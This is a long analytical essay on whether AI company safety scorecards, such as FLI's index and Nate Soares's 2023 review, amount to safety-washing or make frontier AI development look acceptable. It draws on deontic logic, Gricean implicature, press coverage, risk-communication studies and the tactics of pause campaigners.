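Safety-washing means using safety work or safety credentials to look safer than one is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", its environmental equivalent. *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post that proposed the term to people working on AI alignment, opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The post says the oil company Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve but many millions on television advertisements about it, and warns that the source for this might be unfair to Chevron. A commenter remembered already hearing the term a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018.

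*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists ways an AI company could safety-wash. It might choose whichever definition of safety is most convenient, use "safety" to mean only that its models are polite, or set up a safety team and promote it in the media without giving it much power. People may then work for or fund the company without knowing the harm it does, and the public may feel safer than it should. The company also has less reason to make its work safer, since it already gets credit for being safe.

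Safety-washing is close to the third premise, but it has to mislead people, whereas a grade can legitimize development without misleading anyone. A company that advertised its first place in FLI's index but left out its grade of C+ would be safety-washing. If it printed the whole table, it would not be safety-washing, though the advertisement might still attract recruits.

Scorecards can expose safety-washing as well as supply material for it. FLI found, for example, that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but had also tried to silence a critic, which a company would not advertise. Vaintrob suggests outside validation as one remedy for safety-washing but warns that companies might game it.

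The charge also appears in FLI's July 2026 report. One panelist complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for. FLI commented that this narrowness invites a "safety-washing" critique, namely that companies promote a product as "safer than alternatives" when it differs only marginally on the largest risks.

The remark is about the companies, but it raises a problem for anyone who publishes a ranking, because a ranking too presents some developers as safer than the alternatives. In FLI's table, Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ for existential safety, so nearly all of Anthropic's lead comes from other domains. A reader who cares mainly about extinction would learn little from the order of the top two. FLI publishes the domain grades and explains how bad they are, so the index isn't safety-washing, but a company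 that quoted only the ranking would be doing what the panelist described.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper on language models, uses the term more broadly to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate how safe models are. In that sense, safety-washing can happen without any company trying to fool anyone, and a grader who relied on the evaluations in good faith would pass the error on.

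### Authority borrowed from engineering standards

Another criticism concerns why people believe evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations borrow the authority of engineering standards without following the procedures that justify it. They use "standard" to mean an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised professional body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balancing the interests represented and policies for dealing with opposing views.

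In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs write, the evaluations come first and take the place of the missing standard. New evaluations appear constantly, often from the companies that sell the models, and there is little agreement about which to use, so a company can choose the ones that suit it. Policymakers and companies still talk about evaluations as though they were standards, which makes the results seem like neutral, expert judgments.

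Abdu and Jacobs think this has moved authority over AI from regulation to evaluation, and from specialists in fields like consumer protection and civil rights to AI experts. They say evaluations confer legitimacy "in practice, not normatively", which is close to the sociologists' sense, in which people accept the results whether or not they should. One of their examples is testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was much less developed and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. Amodei also said the research was needed to make auditing effective, so a more charitable reading is possible.

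Anton Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations have done well partly because they have an "air of scientific neutrality" and place fairly little burden on industry. If so, the features that make a measurement easy for everyone to accept may also make it less of a threat to the companies.

Abdu and Jacobs write mainly about tests of AI systems, and their criticism only partly applies to company scorecards. FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch don't sell AI models, so they lack the most obvious conflict of interest. SaferAI also bases its criteria on risk management in older industries, where people have argued for decades about how to manage risk. But none of the three has anything like the International Organization for Standardization's voting procedures. FLI chose its own indicators and its own panel of seven reviewers, who decided how much each indicator should count.

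More formal procedures would not fix everything, because companies have sometimes captured the setting of real standards too, for instance by pushing for complicated rules that keep smaller competitors out. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations take place, and want the people AI affects to have a say in both. For a scorecard, that would mean letting more people debate what a company must do to pass, and whether any company should be building these systems, before anyone gives out grades.

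## Whether "safer than its rivals" implies "acceptable"

The second premise of the objection is that audiences take a ranking as approval, either of the company at the top or of frontier development in general. But a ranking doesn't logically imply either kind of approval. "Anthropic is safer than Mistral" is a comparative judgement, and it can be true even if neither company is safe enough, just as one bridge can be stronger than another even if both would collapse under a truck. Someone can therefore consistently rank the companies and want them all to stop.

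A ranking can still be evidence that a company is acceptably safe. A reader who knows only that Anthropic came first has a small reason to think it might be safe enough. Most of that reason disappears once the reader learns that Anthropic received a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. A ranking is therefore more misleading alone than with absolute grades beside it.

Graders also tell companies what they ought to do, such as test a model before releasing it. It may seem odd to hold that a company ought to build its models carefully and also ought not to build them at all. Philosophers have debated a similar problem since 1984, in which a person ought not to commit murder but, if he does, ought to do it gently.

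### The gentle murder case

The philosopher James William Forrester started from two ordinary beliefs, that murder is always wrong and that a violent murder is worse than a gentle one. So it seems that if Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. It plainly doesn't follow that Smith ought to murder Jones. But some standard rules of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what people ought to do and may do, appear to lead to exactly that conclusion. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the derivation, which in a slightly shortened form goes like this:

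1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, Smith murders Jones.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4 and 5).

The conclusion contradicts the first line, because in standard deontic logic a person can't have a duty both to do something and not to do it. The step from 4 to 6 uses a rule that logicians call inheritance. If doing one thing logically involves doing another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. The rule usually sounds harmless. For example, someone who ought to repay a debt by Friday ought to repay the debt.

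The result is especially strange because the third line only describes what Smith does. By this reasoning, Smith could acquire a duty to murder Jones just by murdering him.

### Where the derivation goes wrong

Everyone agrees that the conclusion is false, but Joaquin reports no consensus on which step is at fault. Forrester suspected the inheritance rule, which also causes trouble elsewhere. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, someone who ought to mail a letter also ought, by inheritance, to mail it or burn it, and could claim to have done that second duty by burning it. Dropping the rule would block such results, but also harmless inferences like the one about the debt. Forrester acknowledged that this would badly damage standard deontic logic. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010), a reply, argues that the puzzle is not nearly deep enough to justify such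 a drastic step.

Another repair changes the duty from "if Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to do it gently" to "Smith ought to make it true that if Smith murders Jones, Smith does it gently". Under the standard rules, this new duty and the fact of the murder do not imply a duty to murder gently. (Joaquin's full version starts from a sentence like this, but needs an extra principle to continue.) However, the new duty means very little. Smith can fulfil it by not murdering anyone, so it already follows from the ban on murder. A duty to make it true that if Smith murders Jones, Smith does it violently follows in the same way. This repair therefore loses the idea that gentle murder is less bad.

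A more successful repair treats a conditional obligation as a distinct kind of duty, one about how to do something if one does it, which leaves open whether one may do it. Logicians write it as O(q | p), meaning that q ought to be the case given p. It holds if q is true in all the best possible situations where p is true. In the best situations where Smith murders Jones, the murder is gentle, so O(gentle | murder) is true and O(violent | murder) is false. In the best situations overall, Smith murders nobody, so Smith ought not to murder. These duties don't conflict, and Smith's murdering Jones doesn't change which situations are best overall.

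Critics of this approach ask what use a conditional obligation is if it never becomes an ordinary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common answer is that it becomes one when the condition is settled, meaning it can no longer be changed. Until then, Smith can still leave Jones alone and has a duty to do so. If it is impermissible to kill someone, it is also impermissible to kill them gently.

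Joaquin prefers to say that duties attach to commands and not to facts. On this view, it is a fact that a gentle murder is a murder, but no command follows from it. This isn't entirely convincing, because Joaquin also accepts that the command to go and clean one's room entails the command to go to one's room. By the same reasoning, "murder Jones gently" seems to entail "murder Jones". Which repair is right doesn't matter much for grading, since all of them are ways of explaining why a duty to do something carefully doesn't bring a duty to do it.

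### If you build, test first

People use such duties all the time without confusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses duties that apply when somebody has done, or will do, something wrong. For example, people who have hurt a friend should apologise, and people who return library books late must pay a fine. Charging the fine doesn't imply that returning books late is acceptable. We need duties of this kind because people often neglect their main duties, and what they do next still matters.

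The claim "If a company builds a frontier AI system, it ought to test the system before releasing it" works the same way. It means that the best futures in which the company builds the system include testing, but it leaves open whether the best futures overall include the system. An abolitionist can therefore recommend better testing without contradiction, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could want development to stop and still make its 30 recommendations.

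A company can still stop building the system, so its chief executive can't treat the building as settled and argue that the company's only duty is to build carefully. For a grader with no power to stop the company, the building is closer to a fixed fact, and the grader can reasonably ask how the company could do it least badly.

The comparison with murder assumes that building frontier AI is wrong, which a reformist may well deny. A reformist might prefer the comparison "if you drive, wear a seat belt", since driving isn't wrong. The advice about murder and the advice about driving have the same form, so nobody can tell from "if you build, test first" whether the speaker thinks building is more like murder or more like driving. The murder case shows that advising someone how to do something doesn't imply approval of it, but it gives no reason to think that frontier development is wrong.

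The comparison is also imperfect for many abolitionists. Unlike murder, which is unacceptable however gently it is done, a dangerous activity can become acceptable when done with care. Flying is acceptable largely because airlines inspect their planes and train their pilots. Someone who wants development to stop until it is shown to be safe seems to think enough care could, in principle, make it acceptable too. On that view, a safety grade is relevant to whether a company may build, but a high rank doesn't show that it has done enough.

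### What a grade suggests

But people routinely communicate things that don't follow from what they say, and readers of a scorecard aren't doing deontic logic. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of communication implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan will understand that she isn't going, even though she hasn't said so. On Grice's theory, he can work this out because he assumes she is trying to be helpful, and her answer would be irrelevant if she were going.

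What Barb's reply suggests depends on Alan's question. If he had asked about her plans for the day, the same reply would have suggested nothing about a party. What a ranking suggests also depends on the question. If a manager asks which company's AI model to buy and hears that Anthropic came first for safety, the answer suggests that buying from Anthropic is reasonable. If a legislator asks whether any AI company is safe and hears that the best one got a C+, the answer suggests that none is. FLI publishes one scorecard for both readers, so it can't control which question each has in mind.

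A scorecard's format probably encourages the manager's reading. People mostly encounter letter grades at school, where nobody doubts that the pupils should be studying. A list of good practices also looks like something a company could complete. FLI could have published the same nine companies in reverse order, with Mistral first, under the title "The most reckless AI companies". That ranking would contain the same information, but far fewer people would conclude from it that frontier development is a normal activity that some companies are good at.

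A reader might also expect any organisation that thought nobody should build these systems to say so, and conclude that one publishing grades instead doesn't hold that view. Grice's followers use similar reasoning to explain why "some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do. A speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have been more informative by saying so.

But the encyclopedia points out that this reasoning also predicts suggestions that nobody makes. "Several athletes smoke" is more informative than "some athletes smoke", yet people who say "some" don't normally mean to deny that several do. Grice's theory can therefore explain how a grade might suggest approval, but only evidence about how people read grades can show whether it does.

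### Taking the suggestion back

Speakers can cancel most implicatures of this kind. Someone can say "some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" without contradiction. Graders can likewise add that even the best company falls short. The Center for AI Safety did something similar when it announced that it had signed the statement against Anthropic in November. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted the company's "safety" branding with what it called a reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI.

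That announcement denies that a company known for safety is therefore safe, but it leaves open whether a frontier developer could be safe. Calling one company unsafe may even suggest that another is safe, or that this one could become so. To cancel the suggestion that frontier development is acceptable, a speaker has to deny specifically that it is acceptable.

A cancellation also applies only to the statement it accompanies. When a journalist, recruiter or friend repeats that Anthropic came first and leaves out the warning, they make a new statement with nothing to cancel the suggestion. Graders can make this more or less likely. In July 2025, FLI announced an earlier edition of its index with a headline that began *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) and only then added that all the companies were still falling short. Anyone shortening that headline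 would probably have kept the comparison and cut the warning. The headline for the next edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), put the companies' failings first and the gap between them last.

Repetition could also have a slower effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a figure of speech can spread until its suggested meaning becomes part of the language. Calling a computer program a virus was once a metaphor, but now that is one of the word's meanings. Perhaps "the safest AI company" could similarly change from a comparison into a description that people use without thinking about what it compares. A warning that the company isn't safe would then sound like a quibble. This is speculative, since the encyclopedia's account concerns the meanings of words, not the reputations of companies.

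### A bad grade as condemnation

Defenders of scorecards can also appeal to implicature. Grice's best-known example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's command of English and regular attendance at tutorials. The letter contains only compliments, but readers will conclude that the candidate is bad at philosophy. A C+ for the highest-graded company in the world is similarly faint praise, and an F is open criticism. On this reply, a public report card full of low marks suggests condemnation, so premise 2 gets the audience's reaction backwards.

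This is a good answer to the worry that audiences will approve of a particular company, but a much weaker answer to the worry that they will come to accept frontier development. Terrible reviews of one airline don't turn people against airlines in general. Similarly, the reference letter is damning about the candidate but presupposes that philosophy is worth doing well.

### How the press reported the July index

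Journalists are among the first readers of a scorecard, and several treated the July 2026 edition as bad news. Axios opened by reporting that the largest companies had weakened their safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, and did not mention Anthropic's first place until the third paragraph. Two other outlets emphasized the companies' failings in their headlines: Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and, in Paraguay, La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) ("AI companies fail to meet safety standards, report warns").

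A story by the news agency AFP, which eNCA published as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, combined both readings. Its headline is about the whole industry, but its opening sentence begins by reporting that Anthropic scored highest. The story also reports that all nine companies are failing on existential threats, although three of them got a D or D+ in that domain rather than an F. This supports the defenders' reply, because the journalist evidently considered a D+ a failing grade.

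MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* shares some phrases with the AFP story but changes the emphasis. Its headline puts Anthropic's win before the fact that no company scored above a C+, and the article opens by declaring that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors". It presents similar facts as a success story about one company, whereas the AFP story presents them as a warning about the industry.

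People can call a company the safest without approving of it. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) puts the word in quotation marks in its headline, but its first sentence drops them and says independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. The article uses this to make an accusation sound worse, since the company was facing questions about whether its technology had helped target a girls' school in Iran. Although the article is far from an advertisement, it reduced a ranking of nine companies, in which the top grade was a C+, to a superlative that anyone could quote without that context.

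Some articles addressed people choosing an AI supplier. Enterprise DNA recommended the index to business leaders deciding which vendors to trust with their operations and customer data, though it said at the outset that the highest grade was a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, calling the index more useful for judging how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products. It warned that the scores don't certify any model and advised buyers to ask for test results and explanations of weakened commitments. Both articles treat buying from some frontier developer as normal. Those purchases fund the industry even if the buyer thinks the grades are low.

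The articles therefore give little support to the claim that grades make companies look good, and somewhat more to the claim that grades make frontier development look normal. Axios, AFP, Krishan and eWeek all described problems with the companies' conduct, but none mentioned that the index covers whether companies support a prohibition on superintelligence. Krishan came closest to addressing whether companies should build it, by reporting the reviewers' demand for pause commitments that don't depend on competitors and quoting Tegmark on the need for binding standards. Axios and Krishan also quoted Tegmark's complaint that the companies keep racing to build superintelligence.

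A handful of articles can show that a reading is possible but not how common it is, because they are not a random sample and not all independent. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) is the same AFP story, so counting it separately would count one journalist's choice twice. The articles also show what journalists wrote, not what readers concluded. Someone might read the Axios story and remember only that Anthropic came first.

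The critical tone of the coverage may not come from the grades. Axios and Iowa Public Radio led with the finding that companies had weakened their pledges, which FLI could have published without ranking anyone. The clearest example of low grades producing a hostile story is Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, which covered the previous edition. Kulp put some of the worst grades in the headline, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and joked that tech companies wouldn't want to stick this report card on the fridge.

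### Experiments on comparative information

Medical researchers have tested whether people treat "better than average" as "good enough". *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?* reports an experiment with 249 women visiting a hospital cafeteria. Each woman read about a pill that helps prevent breast cancer and was randomly assigned to imagine that her risk of the disease was above or below average. Women told to imagine an above-average risk rated their likelihood of taking the pill higher (2.79 compared with 2.23) and were more likely to believe that it would reduce their risk.

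Some of this is sensible, since the comparison is informative to someone who knows nothing else about their risk. But a below-average risk can still be large, and other women's health doesn't change how well the pill works. If people judge AI companies in a similar way, learning that a company is safer than its rivals might make them less interested in protection from it, such as regulation.

The experiment has limits as evidence about scorecards. The women were imagining their own health, not judging a company, and their risk wasn't given a letter grade. Both groups also received a comparison, so the difference between them could mean that a good comparison reassures people, that a bad one alarms them, or both. FLI's ranking might reassure readers about Anthropic and alarm them about Mistral.

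Advice on communicating medical risks recognises both a benefit and a drawback of comparisons. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* suggests that comparisons can help, because a woman told she has a 5% chance of developing breast cancer within five years may not realise that this is above average. But it warns that telling people only that their risk is below average might make them less motivated to protect themselves. This favours showing a company's absolute grade wherever its rank appears on a scorecard, although there is no equivalent of the 5% figure for an AI company.

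To test this directly, researchers could show some people the facts about the nine companies without a ranking, others the ranking alone, and others the ranking with its grades and warnings. They could then ask everyone whether they trust the top company and, separately, whether anyone should be building these systems. Asking again a month later would show whether people remembered the warnings or only which company came first.

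## How critics who want development stopped judge safety practices

When critics who want AI development stopped assess AI companies, readers may conclude that the best company is safe enough, or companies may conclude that nothing they do will satisfy the critics and ignore the criticism. Critics have tried at least five ways to avoid these outcomes. They have ranked companies while giving them all failing grades, graded companies partly on whether they support a halt, judged a company against its own stated beliefs, made a small demand alongside a large one, and refused to distinguish between companies.

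### Failing every company and ranking them anyway

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. Nate Soares published a review of the answers as the summit began. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that once hoped to work out how to build superintelligence safely and now calls for an international treaty against building it. He wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards AI smarter than humans, but he still reviewed the answers in all nine areas and ranked six of the companies. He left out Inflection because it was a late addition to the list.

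Soares concluded that none of the policies was close to adequate, but some were importantly better than others. He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with a large gap before Google DeepMind and Microsoft, another before Amazon and a third before Meta. In a footnote, he said he would give every company an F, although some would get "a much higher F grade than others".

His review also included a ranking by Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, and one by reviewers at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre in Cambridge.

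| Company | Soares | Gray | CFI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1= | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1= | 2= |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2= |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 2= |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The CFI reviewers checked only whether each policy met the government's requirements, while Soares judged how good the policies were and thought all of them implied "huge and unnecessary risks". Their rankings were still almost the same. Readers can therefore learn very little from a ranking about whether its author wants the companies to continue.

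Soares's review also rejects frontier development itself. The government's first area was "responsible capability scaling", which means managing the risks as AI systems become more powerful. He responded that "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now". Anyone who reads the whole review will therefore know that Soares did not endorse Anthropic by ranking it first.

He also explained why someone who wants a halt might care about details such as tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought these tests were valuable mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary, and might slow the companies down in the meantime. A reformist who hopes development will continue may recommend the same tests because they make it safer.

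As with any warning attached to a ranking, people can repeat the ranking and leave out the warning. Soares made this easy by putting the ranking on its own line in the main text and the Fs in a footnote.

The review gave every company an F, but it also contained things they could act on. Soares welcomed companies' attempts to write down the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He said the situation would look much less dire if developers promised not to scale up unless they really needed to, and specified in advance what would count as needing to.

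A company can improve a policy document without changing what it does. Soares preferred Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because it seemed to treat a future, more dangerous level of AI more seriously and gave it more "lip service". Gray complained that there often wasn't much to evaluate. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another up to $20,000, but it was hard to tell whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that named no figure paid more. Gray thought a meaningful assessment would have to look at companies' track records.

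Soares proposed something closer to a test of risk tolerance. He wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much danger each company imposes on everyone else, partly to help decide whether the companies should be allowed to continue. In theory, he wrote, a company could then pay an insurance premium directly to the people it puts at risk. Such a premium would give companies a much stronger reason to be careful than a letter grade does. But a company that had paid might claim to have bought the right to continue, so even this scheme could make development look acceptable. The scheme would also require reliable estimates of catastrophic risk, which nobody has.

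### Making support for a halt part of the grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes support for the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as an indicator on its scorecard. FLI reasons that an endorsement publicly commits people to restraint, especially if it comes from a company's leaders.

By the July 2026 edition, six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. FLI recorded no signatures from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only chief executive to sign. Z.ai received a D for information sharing, the domain that includes this indicator, while Anthropic received a B+.

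That result is less odd than it looks, because the indicator is one of ten in its domain, which is one of six. FLI lets reviewers choose their own weights, but if every indicator in the domain counted equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score. A company that went from no credit to full credit on it would gain about 0.07 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. That would be enough to lift Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+ and xAI to a D-, but only because all three scores are just below a grade boundary.

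An abolitionist may object that this makes stopping look like one more good practice, roughly as important as publishing a model's instructions. A company can refuse to support a halt and still come first. Failing every company that doesn't endorse the prohibition would be meant to stop people from seeing any company as acceptable, but the strictest version of that rule, which requires a leader's signature, would single out one of the less careful companies. Only Z.ai could pass, and it publishes no safety framework and has an F in existential safety. FLI describes its policy of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

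Signing also requires little of a company. The statement asks for a prohibition that would apply to everyone, so a company can support it and continue building until governments act, as Z.ai has done. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since someone can support a higher tax without volunteering to pay it early. But the indicator measures what a company's leaders think the rules should be, and is weak evidence of what the company will do.

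A pledge to pause is a better test because it restricts the company that makes it. FLI's reviewers criticised retreats from these pledges more sharply than almost anything else. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected to clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors don't apply similar ones. If every company has such a clause, one company relaxing its safeguards could allow all the others to do the same.

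It is much less clear how the retreats affected the companies' grades. Anthropic still had the highest mark for its safety framework, and its overall grade was the same as in the previous edition. Since the reviewers' individual marks are confidential and the weights aren't fixed, outsiders can't tell how much better Anthropic would have done if it had kept its pledge, and a company deciding whether to keep a pledge can't tell how much doing so would help its grade.

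Companies have begun to support pausing without promising to do it. Within a few days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported keeping a slowdown or pause as an option. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also said he would back one. According to FLI, all of these offers depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ends. FLI still listed OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development as one of the company's highlights, although FLI's panel insisted that a pledge to pause should not depend on competitors.

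Some reformists would defend the conditions. Carl Shulman, a researcher who declined to sign the 2023 call for a six-month pause, has argued that a voluntary pause is worth more later, when AI is more dangerous, and that pausing early could use up the chance to pause then. He viewed a binding agreement among the great powers more favorably. On this view, FLI's panel is asking for the wrong pledge.

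Grading companies on pausing at least reminds readers that continuing is a choice. But it has worked poorly as an incentive so far, since the four highest-ranked companies have all weakened or dropped their pledges.

### Holding a company to its own beliefs

In November 2026, the same month as the public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, Soares posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) under the username So8res. Unlike his earlier review, it starts from what leaders of AI companies say themselves, rather than marking Anthropic against a list of practices. These leaders say that superintelligence has a sizable chance of destroying humanity, but that they can't stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors.

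Soares then asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than others, and whether being paid billions of dollars makes a difference. He writes that he doesn't have "a confident answer", but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

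This obligation is conditional, but it differs from "if you build, test first", which a company can satisfy while building forever. If a company succeeded in changing the circumstances, it would lose the excuse that someone worse will build superintelligence anyway. The duty therefore doesn't suggest that a company could complete a list of improvements and then justifiably keep building.

Soares also declines to say in the essay whether building more safely than rivals is wrong, so a reader could conclude that a company is entitled to build if it campaigns hard enough for everyone to stop. His 2023 statement that any technical work towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable level of risk is much harder to mistake for permission. The two positions are compatible, because a race can be unacceptable for the world even if it's unclear what one participant should do when it can't end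 the race.

The essay suggests a step that a company could take immediately and with little technical work, which is to answer questions about AI's dangers directly. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had recently resigned from Anthropic, and said that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

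A company also can't easily dismiss the standard as an outsiders' invention, because it consists of the company's own beliefs. In a related recommendation, FLI's panel urged people to hold companies to their own words.

But this standard is hardest on the companies that admit the most about the danger. FLI found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral came last in the index, but critics can't accuse it of failing to act on a belief that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic is an easier target because its leaders have said a lot about the danger. If critics punish only inconsistency, a company can avoid criticism by doing more about the danger or by saying less about it, and saying less is easier. Leaders can also change their minds honestly, so a gap between an old statement and a new policy doesn't by itself show bad faith.

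Even people who agree on what Anthropic has done could judge it differently. Mowshowitz, who criticises the company in detail but praises some of its decisions, writes that it looks great to someone who thinks AI safety problems are hard but solvable with its approaches. To someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that, he writes, things look grim for every company. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to make AI safe, and studying Anthropic's conduct more closely can only partly resolve it.

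### Asking for something small on the way to something large

In early 2024 Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, was planning a general protest at OpenAI's office when a more specific grievance arose. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports that in January OpenAI removed a ban on using its products for "military and warfare" from its usage policies. A week later, news came out that the company was working on software projects for the Pentagon.

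Elmore made restoring the ban the protest's "small ask". She explained afterwards that PauseAI's "big ask" is always to pause AI, and that a small ask usually gives journalists a reason to cover the event. OpenAI could have restored the ban without giving up its main business.

The protesters also used their smaller demand to support their larger one. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quotes a complaint that OpenAI's policies are pointless "if they don't actually restrict OpenAI from doing anything they want". The argument is that a company that can quietly rewrite its rules can't regulate itself, so someone else has to regulate it. A critic can make this argument about any broken promise without implying that a company that kept its promises would be safe.

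Elmore expected most onlookers to learn nothing of the protest's message beyond "Pause AI". If so, few of them would have concluded that PauseAI would be content with an OpenAI that avoided military work. People who looked into the details, which is where the protest had problems, would have been more likely to get that impression.

Elmore's press release mistakenly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its founding principles, when it had changed only its usage policies. She spent hours correcting the error wherever she could find it, and told protesters about it in a group chat. Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, thought the correction missed the main problem. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, he argued that OpenAI could have provided harmful services to the Pentagon under a separate agreement, without changing the rules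 for its public products. He also objected that Elmore had told people OpenAI was starting to work with the Pentagon while leaving out important information.

The "EA" in the title stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many early campaigners on AI risk belonged to it. Samin wanted the community to find a way to prevent similar unilateral decisions. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit to the movement's procedures. She denied deliberately misleading anyone, but later conceded that some of the wording assumed OpenAI was being hypocritical and that she would have removed it had she been thinking more clearly. She had thought Samin's main point was that the military work was harmless because it concerned cybersecurity, which she did not see as the central issue.

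The dispute shows a risk of this approach. Someone who wants OpenAI to stop everything has little reason to care whether a particular contract is harmful, so they may not check very carefully. But people who join a protest about a contract presumably do care. If the accusation turns out to be exaggerated, the company can easily answer it, and the demand to stop everything also loses credibility.

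Despite the protests, OpenAI agreed in 2026 to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified networks. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people joined an online boycott campaign, QuitGPT, in response. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a much smaller crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters chanting against a "robot war" and a surveillance state, and calls the movement's politics half-formed. The numbers aren't comparable, because joining an online campaign takes far less effort than attending a protest, but a specific grievance about military AI seems able to attract many people who have never asked for a pause.

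Boycotting one company can also bring back the comparison between companies that abolitionists were trying to avoid. The boycott of OpenAI over its Pentagon deal followed Anthropic's refusal to grant the Pentagon similar access. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude punishes OpenAI but gives the money to another frontier developer, and may now consider that developer acceptable. PauseAI can repeat its demand for a pause at its own events, but it can't control how 1.5 million people interpret a boycott.

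A reformist might keep the small demand and drop the large one. Shulman has argued that an early pause would use up a lot of political capital relative to its benefit, and that campaigners would do better to pursue goals such as giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies. Elmore thinks this misjudges public opinion. In her view, people become more willing to support a pause as they hear about it more, so campaigners who ever want one have to start asking now.

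### Refusing to make distinctions

Elmore has since become better known for a blunter approach. In the 2026 interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." The interview covers her public disputes with employees of both companies and with several people outside the companies who also worry about AI.

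She compared frontier development to a speeding train with no brakes. People who wanted to go somewhere good on it could restart it later, so she didn't trust anyone reluctant to stop it first. She put the probability of disaster at 50 to 60%, but said her objection didn't depend on disaster being more likely than not, because the risk was already intolerable. She also suspected that some shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI hoped their company would win.

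She also complains more generally that most people who do safety research either work for AI companies or depend on them for access to the models. A scorecard that relies on companies to answer its survey has a milder form of the same problem.

This approach does more than the others to keep readers from inferring that a "better" company is an acceptable one, since it never calls any company better. It also gives companies no reason to improve, because a company that doubled its safety spending would get the same criticism. Elmore would probably not see that as a flaw, since she aims her criticism largely at people who are considering joining the companies or who make joining look respectable. If it worked, Anthropic would lose some of the recruits that a good reputation brings.

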